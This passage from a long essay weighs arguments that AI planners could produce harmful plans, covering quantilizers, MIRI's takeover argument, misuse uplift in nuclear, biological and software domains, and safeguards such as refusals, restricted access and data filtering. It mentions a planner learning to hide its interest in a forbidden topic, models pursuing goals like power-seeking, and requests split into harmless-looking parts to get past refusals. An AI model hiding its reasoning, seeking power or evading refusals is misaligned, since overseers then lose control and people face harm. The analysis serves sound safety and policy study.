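Evan Hubinger, who had made a counting argument of the kind they criticised, replied that it should give more weight to simple solutions, as training does. With that weighting, the argument no longer predicts that networks fail on new questions. This keeps the method usable, but anyone using it must still show that the harmful solutions are the simple ones. Wentworth, as Raemon's dialogue portrays him, thinks they are, because "do whatever achieves the goal" takes far fewer bits to specify than human values do. Pope had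 argued earlier, in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, that developers have more control than this suggests. They adjust the whole system directly and can penalise it for bad behaviour, whereas evolution shaped people only indirectly, through their genes.

Bensinger expected the objection about training and answered that current methods are on course to produce something closer to a randomly sampled plan than to the plans of brilliant, well-meaning people. He thinks this is true even of systems trained on human writing, because a system could predict people without being much like a person, just as it can predict clouds without being at all like a cloud.

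His answer is more convincing for tasks that people have often planned before. For centuries, banks have written plans to cut losses, so a planner trained on human text has many examples to follow, and Bensinger's random plan is a poor guide to what it will suggest. But nobody has written a working plan for copying a brain into software. A planner that found one would have gone well beyond its examples, and nobody could say with much confidence what else the plan contained.

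### Seven bits or thirty-three

An optimistic researcher in Raemon's dialogue accepts that the search may turn up harmful plans, and proposes reading the plans and discarding the harmful ones. One reply is that people may misjudge the plans, as the finance director might. Another is that there could be far too many to read. The Wentworth character in the dialogue suspects that people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding half of them reasonable.

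A commenter who was more hopeful argued that rarity matters less than it seems. If one plan in 100 is good, picking one out takes

log₂ 100 ≈ 7 bits,

and if only one in ten billion is good,

log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33 bits.

So a problem that sounds a hundred million times harder takes about five times as many bits. If people can tell good plans from bad, developers can train a model to imitate their judgments, then train the planner to produce plans that the model rates as good. The commenter saw no reason this should work for 7 bits but fail for 33.

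A critic replied that judging plans takes a lot of human time. If it takes ten hours to think through the consequences of one plan, and one plan in ten billion is good, people would have to spend about 10¹¹ hours, or more than 11 million years, before they could expect to see a good one. (The critic used a figure of a hundred million plans and got about 100,000 years.) Until then every verdict would be "bad", and a model trained on those verdicts would have nothing to learn from.

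The hopeful commenter answered that people can compare two bad plans and mark the part of a plan that is wrong. In an experiment on learning from human preferences, people taught a system to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, starting long before any attempt succeeded. The critic agreed that this would help, but doubted that people can always tell when an attempt is close to succeeding. It is easy to tell whether a self-driving car has crashed and hard to build one that never will. Some codes are worse still, because anyone can instantly check a guess at the original message, but an almost correct guess looks no better than a completely wrong one.

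Comparing plans would probably reveal the harm in some bad plans but not in others. Closing four branches visibly hurts fewer customers than closing eleven, so a planner could learn from comparisons to do less of that kind of harm. A fusion generator with one overlooked use as a bomb looks just like a generator with none, so the planner would learn nothing from comparing the two designs unless somebody already suspected the flaw. The hopeful commenter claimed only that the method would work for most problems of the sort machine learning deals with. They also thought 33 bits was far too low for real plans, and their even-odds estimate was somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 bits.

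Rarity matters much more once the judge makes mistakes, as another commenter showed. Suppose a judge accepts every good plan and wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a million. If one plan in 100 is good, about 10,000 good plans pass for every harmful one. If one in ten billion is good, the figures are reversed:

10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ = 10,000 harmful plans pass for each good one.

More checks would help. If two judges both had to approve a plan, and each was independently fooled one time in 100,000, they would accept about as many harmful plans as good ones. But plans that fool one careful judge tend to fool the next, so a bank would gain less than this from adding judges.

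### Quantilizers

If a harder search makes the winning plan more likely to exploit something the score leaves out, developers could make the system search less hard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, worked out a way to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, a system that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

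Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution. This is a set of actions with a probability for each. At the bank, it could be the plans that experienced consultants would write, with common plans more probable than unusual ones. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1/100, software could approximate this by generating 1,000 consultant-like plans, keeping the ten that save the most money, and choosing one of them at random.

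Let p(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution. A quantilizer chooses the plan with probability

p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest score that plans exceed with probability at most q. Plans that tie at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to p.

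Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does and the score doesn't count, and suppose that c is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) over the top plans ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution,

because leaving plans out of a sum can't increase it when no term is negative. If the consultants' plans would ruin the depositors one time in 100,000, the quantilizer's will do so at most one time in 1,000. Nobody has to know which plans are ruinous, or why.

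According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other method can offer a better guarantee without staying closer to the base distribution. If a method makes one plan much more likely than the consultants would, all the hidden harm might be in that plan. A system that always picks the highest-scoring plan puts all its probability on that plan, so there is no limit on how badly it can do.

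The guarantee holds only if hidden effects are harmful or neutral. Suppose most consultants would keep the last branch in a poor district open, but the score counts only money. The plans in the top hundredth may all close that branch, and the bank would lose a benefit nobody had thought to include in the score. If hidden benefits can be large enough, the only safe value of q is 1, which means copying the consultants. *When to use quantilization* adds that copying is also best when the top plans score barely better than the average one, since there is then little to gain from doing anything else.

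The size of q connects the method to the dispute about bits. A 2021 LessWrong post equates a quantilizer with an optimizer that has limited output. A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ does roughly as well as a system that chooses the best plan it can express in n bits, which resembles the low-bandwidth oracle choosing from a short list of answers. If one in 100 plans in the base distribution is good, q can be 1/100 and harm rises at most a hundredfold. If only one in ten billion is good, q has to be about that small, and the bound allows ten billion times the original harm. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks that people can already do fairly well, but offers almost no protection on the tasks that worry Yudkowsky.

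A quantilizer's behaviour also depends heavily on its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, using a base distribution in which every option is equally likely. Searching less hard is no protection if most of the top-ranked options are harmful. According to *Soft optimizer*, one clear advantage of using human plans as the base is that a quantilizer is less likely than a maximizer to build a more powerful optimizer and hand the problem over to it. People rarely do that, so few of the plans the quantilizer draws from will include it. The same source warns that if a good future is very unlikely as things stand, a quantilizer would tend to fail to bring it about.

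Quantilizers are also harder to use safely on long plans. A quantilizer that chooses a whole plan at once with q = 1/10 makes any given plan at most ten times as likely as it would be if the consultants chose. If it chooses five steps one after another with the same q, it can make a particular sequence 10⁵ times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once is much safer, but nobody can write down a whole plan for 30 experiments.

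Quantilizers have remained mostly theoretical. LessWrong describes them more as a tool for thinking about the problem than as a design someone could build, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train one was an open question. A language model trained on human writing could supply a rough base distribution. But the bound depends heavily on very rare and very harmful plans, and a model probably resembles people least in its rarest outputs.

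### MIRI's restatement

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the case again with a different emphasis. Bensinger located the danger in the plan and wanted to avoid talk of "agents", whereas *The Problem* focuses on AI systems that behave as if they had goals. It treats solving problems over a long period as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win and changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks it. Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win, and MIRI expects a far more capable system to treat people's resources in the same way, without any hatred. *The Problem* adds that behaviour which looks like power-seeking in one setting would pass for "good hustle" in another, so developers can't simply find the dangerous part and remove it.

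MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term result. A system that writes one memo and stops doesn't fit that definition, but one that the bank consults every month, and that adjusts its advice until the losses end, comes much closer, even though people carry out every step. The restatement therefore applies most directly to agents, whose actions a gate can hold, and to long advisory relationships, which a gate doesn't cover. For a single written plan, the argument still depends on Bensinger's version and on how much a random plan resembles one from a trained planner.

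A commenter on Raemon's dialogue questioned whether long-term planning has to be so single-minded. Someone who spends five minutes tidying a kitchen sticks to that goal throughout, but someone who spends a year looking for a new job may want a different job by the end. People's aims change as they learn, and the commenter thought an AI system's aims might too. This suggests that the bank would be safer if, instead of asking for a ten-year plan, it asked for a plan covering one quarter and then decided again what it wanted. The commenter's point doesn't help with an oracle that answers one fixed question.

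MIRI concludes that developers should stop building towards systems that far surpass people, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments don't act. Critics have objected more to that confidence than to the worry. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published later in 2025, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98 percent likely. The reply interprets MIRI's core argument as being about how well people can predict what AI systems will do. If that reading is right, evidence about how trained systems behave should matter more than any estimate of how many possible plans are harmful.

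### Whoever presses the button

Premise 4 is that carrying out the plan is dangerous, and in Bensinger's example all the harm comes after somebody presses the button. Soares and Yudkowsky both accepted that describing a plan differs from executing it. So even if the other premises are true, a bank that has found a terrible plan but hasn't carried it out has lost nothing so far. The argument gives the bank a reason to distrust plans it can't judge, but not, by itself, a reason to forbid the planner from looking for them.

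The argument does show that some familiar arrangements offer little protection. Having a clerk rather than software carry out a harmful plan helps only if the clerk can recognise the harm. Using a planner with no goals of its own also helps little, because if it is asked for the highest-scoring plan, it can return the same one as a planner plotting against the bank. Scientist AI's check on answers might still withhold that plan, but only if the Predictor foresaw the harm.

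Yudkowsky and Bensinger would rather limit the search for plans, which conflicts with the principle of free planning. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if anyone found a solution that worked, he expected the first one to be 98 percent keeping the system from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, and 2 percent letting it think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills people. Bensinger wants planners that draw on a much narrower range of plans but are still powerful enough to be useful. Drexler's wargames are close to the opposite, because they depend on a free search for destructive strategies.

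Nobody yet knows how to enforce such a limit. Bensinger himself says that people can't inspect a system to verify that it is thinking only about a particular room. Training a planner to avoid a topic might only teach it to hide its interest. Until someone can check what a planner is thinking about, a bank that wants to restrict those thoughts would still have to check what the planner does and what people do with its plans.

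## How far a written plan is from the harm

A bank can choose not to act on a terrible plan, but a thief with a plan for emptying the bank's accounts will try to use it. The bank's safety then depends on how much work the thief still has to do to carry out the plan.

For deliberate misuse of this kind, the chance of harm is a product:

chance of harm = P × C.

Suppose somebody who wants to cause harm has a 10 percent chance of getting a plan that would work, and an AI system that writes plans for anybody raises that chance to 90 percent. If their chance of carrying out the plan once they have it is one in 1,000, the chance of harm rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. If it is one half, the chance of harm rises from 5 to 45 percent. The system makes the harm nine times as likely in both cases, but the increase is 8 in 10,000 in the first and 40 percentage points in the second.

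AI help may also raise C because a chatbot, unlike a sheet of paper, can answer questions when a step goes wrong. How much difference this makes depends on the obstacles between the plan and the result, which vary greatly by field.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone. The aim was to show what an unnamed "Nth country" could do without access to secrets. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists had to avoid classified information and communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following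 year.

By the end of 1966 Dobson and Selden had a final design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. They learned only after their last briefing at the laboratory that it would probably have worked. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

P was therefore already high in the 1960s for a government with good physicists. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. But they said they could have finished a simpler design much sooner, and chose a type they found more interesting and thought had more potential.

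The experiment produced a design, but nobody built the weapon. The design took about three person-years. The experiment's cost estimate for the plants to make the nuclear material was about $60 million in the dollars of the time, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. If the plants employed 300 people, running them for one year would take about a hundred times as much labour as the design did.

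### What the drawings leave out

Turning a design into a weapon takes skill as well as money and materials. In a 1995 paper reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), MacKenzie and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons depend on a good deal of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions don't convey. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write down how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a textbook.

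Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought in 1942 that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because tasks that had looked like simple engineering kept turning into research.

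MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't. Others said a physicist with the right background needed about five years on the job to become useful.

Countries that obtained bomb designs still had to learn how to build from them. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that Soviet scientists then set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. It is unclear how much of that time was due to missing skill, because producing the plutonium in a country ruined by war also took an enormous effort.

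A better comparison comes from the United States, where the shortage of material was less of an issue. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes how the weapons designers at Livermore, which opened in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. The designers were trying new designs rather than copying old ones, which may partly explain the failures.

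In the Nth Country Experiment, three people with no experience of weapons produced a credible design. But the experiment tested only the design, and the "test" was hypothetical, so it is weaker evidence against all this than it first appears. In the laboratory's briefings, Frank himself made a point much like MacKenzie and Spinardi's. He recalled the common postwar belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, and said most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. The experiment and the interviews do conflict over whether a beginner's design would have worked the first time, and only building it could have settled that.

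MacKenzie and Spinardi also give reasons not to rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Some of the relevant skill exists in civilian nuclear power and other industries, and they couldn't rule out an easier route to a crude weapon. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The delay gives other governments time to notice. For a small group without a state behind it, the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, which a written plan doesn't supply.

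### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has no single obstacle as large as obtaining nuclear material, so more depends on laboratory skill. AI models do very well on the written side. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. Novices can use some of this knowledge, at least on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent.

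Researchers call such a gain uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system's help than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a laboratory trial at the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was not dangerous, but a kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

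Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

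Other results suggest AI gave some help. In growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

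The trial measured P and C together, since participants had to find a method as well as carry it out, and AI had trouble with both. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences for one task that required exact ones. People with AI asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the hard part was learning manual skills. Both groups also did much better than expected at growing cells, which experts had thought depended heavily on tacit knowledge, so people can evidently learn some of these skills without a teacher.

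The trial's results could be misleading in either direction. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they had only four hours of training and used models from 2025, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Later models make fewer mistakes, and people who already have laboratory skills may gain more than beginners. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people who ran the trial, calls for studies of experts and says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect outside them.

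Even a large uplift at the bench need not increase the danger in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about a future trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five. They thought such a result would go with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. If a share x of the risk grows fivefold and the rest stays the same, then

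5x + (1 − x) = 2,

so x is one quarter. The forecasters answered as though three quarters of the risk had nothing to do with how well novices perform in a laboratory. Their judgment deserves some caution, because forecasters who had not yet seen the results of Active Site's trial expected 12 percent of people without AI and 27 percent of people with it to finish the core tasks.

### When a machine does the handwork

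Tacit knowledge can become part of a machine. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine for it, and staff only need to learn to use the machine. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that partial automation may spread other skills whose scarcity has kept people from making biological weapons.

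Automated laboratories could take this further, because a customer sends instructions and machines do the work. Robots have already run some of the experiments that GPT-5 designed, with people's help. Where such services work well, C depends less on skill and more on whether the laboratory accepts the order.

This also gives a gate something to check, because an automated laboratory receives every step as an instruction before anything happens. A person working alone in a garage sends no request that software could hold. For GPT-5's later experiments, software checked whether the machines could perform them. A policy could also require checks on what an experiment would produce and who had ordered it. Whoever writes that policy would need to recognise a dangerous project from its parts, which is as difficult here as with several innocent errands that add up to a fraud.

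### Software flaws

A computer will carry out an attack written as a program, with no need for manual skill or a factory. A good programmer or an AI system may be able to write the attack from just a description of a flaw in ordinary words. If a thief learned of a flaw in the bank's payment software, C could be close to one until the bank repaired it.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs that exploited them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

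Google DeepMind's findings on RSA raise the same problem in cryptography. RSA is a method of encrypting and signing data that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had taken only weeks to find two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old and relatively short kind. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. An attack on a code is a calculation, so somebody who has the full method needs no manual skill to use it. They may still need more computing power than they can afford, in which case the cost keeps C low.

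Defenders also benefit when text is easy to turn into action. A description of a flaw helps the software's maker write a fix, which the bank can install without building anything. But if an attacker needs a day to use a published flaw and the bank takes two weeks to install the fix, the bank is exposed for 13 days. Companies that find flaws therefore often tell the maker privately before publishing them. There is no comparable fix for a biological attack, because nobody can protect a whole population overnight.

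### Knowledge as a hazard

True information can be dangerous before anyone misuses it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this danger an information hazard in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, and defined it as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separates detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ, from general ideas that are dangerous even without details. He adds that drawing attention to information people already have can also create a risk.

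The distinction matters for free planning because a planner can reveal an idea without writing a complete plan. The Livermore physicists benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible, and researchers who learn that RSA has a certain kind of weakness know where to look. Either piece of information can raise P, although nobody could carry out an attack with it alone.

An American court considered a case of this sort in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had spent six months working out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He visited weapons plants, interviewed staff and read published material, then wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The government asked the court to stop publication. It argued that even public facts could endanger the country when combined, and that the article also contained ideas that had never been published.

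In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He didn't think it would let its readers make one. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and many capable scientists. In terms of the formula, the article mattered because some governments already had a fairly high C.

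Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but later courts and lawmakers could correct that, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, which nobody could correct. He called this a "disparity of risk" and on 28 March ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. As far as he knew, no American court had ever issued such an order against a publication.

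The order lasted about six months. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out his own design. With similar information now in print, the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ruled on the order, so Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, could still describe Warren's opinion as a precedent for decisions about secrecy.

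The attempt to suppress the information may have helped to spread it. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the lawsuit attracted a great deal of attention and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses. An AI system's refusal to answer a question can have a similar effect on a small scale. If the system answers nine questions about a method and refuses the tenth, the user learns which step somebody considers important.

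Warren's argument about unequal mistakes is reasonable, but it needs a limit. Almost any work on physics or disease has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and if that chance always outweighed the harm of not publishing, nobody could publish anything on those subjects. A court or developer that uses the argument also has to estimate how much a particular text would change P, and whether the reader could get the same help elsewhere.

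### Refusing to answer

AI companies already treat some text as dangerous. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists their safeguards against biological weapons, including Anthropic software that classifies messages in real time. It also reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, refuses 98 percent of requests for help with such weapons.

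Whether 98 percent is enough depends on how often people can try. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, somebody who made 50 attempts would have a

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

chance of at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a question once will tend to refuse similar ones. One answer is also far from a complete plan. But a determined person can rewrite a request or divide it into harmless-looking parts, and a refusal rate measured on openly dangerous questions doesn't cover those.

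The figure also doesn't count the honest users who are refused. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 biology questions come from people who want to do harm, and that a model refuses nearly all of those along with 1 percent of the rest. It would refuse about 1,000 honest questions to stop about 10 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile to prevent a weapon that could kill millions, but it would not be for protecting most of the information a bank wants to keep from thieves.

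A refusal doesn't limit what the model thinks about before it answers, so the model can still plan freely. But a developer who has the model refuse no longer assumes that displaying a plan is harmless until somebody acts on it. The developer now has to check what text means, which is much harder than comparing a payment with a limit.

### Choosing who may ask

Anthropic instead restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview. Organisations with access could ask the model to search for flaws and read what it found. This keeps most of the benefit that Drexler wants from a free search for attacks, provided that the people with access are defenders. It also lowers P for everybody else, without anyone having to judge each sentence.

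Restricted access also leaves out defenders whom the developer hasn't chosen. A small bank that writes its own payment software might need the model as much as a large software company does, but have no way to get it. The protection lasts only until another developer releases a model with similar abilities, or somebody shares or steals an account. Intermediaries already resell access to American models. A delay helps a lot in software, where the chosen organisations can use it to make repairs. In biology, a few months' warning doesn't remove the weakness, so restricted access would have to last much longer to do the same good.

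With this remedy, the planner can think about anything and write it down. But the developer no longer assumes, as Karnofsky did about his tool, that any user can safely look at the output and discard what they don't want.

### Removing the knowledge

Refusals and restricted accounts don't work well once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anybody can then run a copy and train it to stop refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, so that the models never learned the material.

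To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the researchers trained the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, or about 225 million words. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

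The protection has a large gap, because the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the question. An assistant with a search tool might therefore find what its developers had removed, if the material is anywhere on the internet. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, so the experiments can't rule out that a much more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology the filter left in, as the Livermore physicists did from ordinary physics.

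Filtering works better in some fields than others. A developer can remove specialised material about dangerous viruses and still have a model that knows a good deal of medicine. Software knowledge can't be divided as cleanly, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding as writing or repairing the program. A model that knew too little to attack the bank's payment system would probably be of little use to the programmers who maintain it.

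Of the three remedies, this one departs furthest from free planning. It limits what the planner can think of, much as Yudkowsky wanted, and nobody has to read the planner's thoughts, because a planner can't easily use knowledge it never acquired. But it also makes the planner less helpful to people who ask for good reasons. If the developers had filtered out everything about bank fraud, the bank could still ask how a thief might empty its accounts, but the planner would know less about it than the thief.
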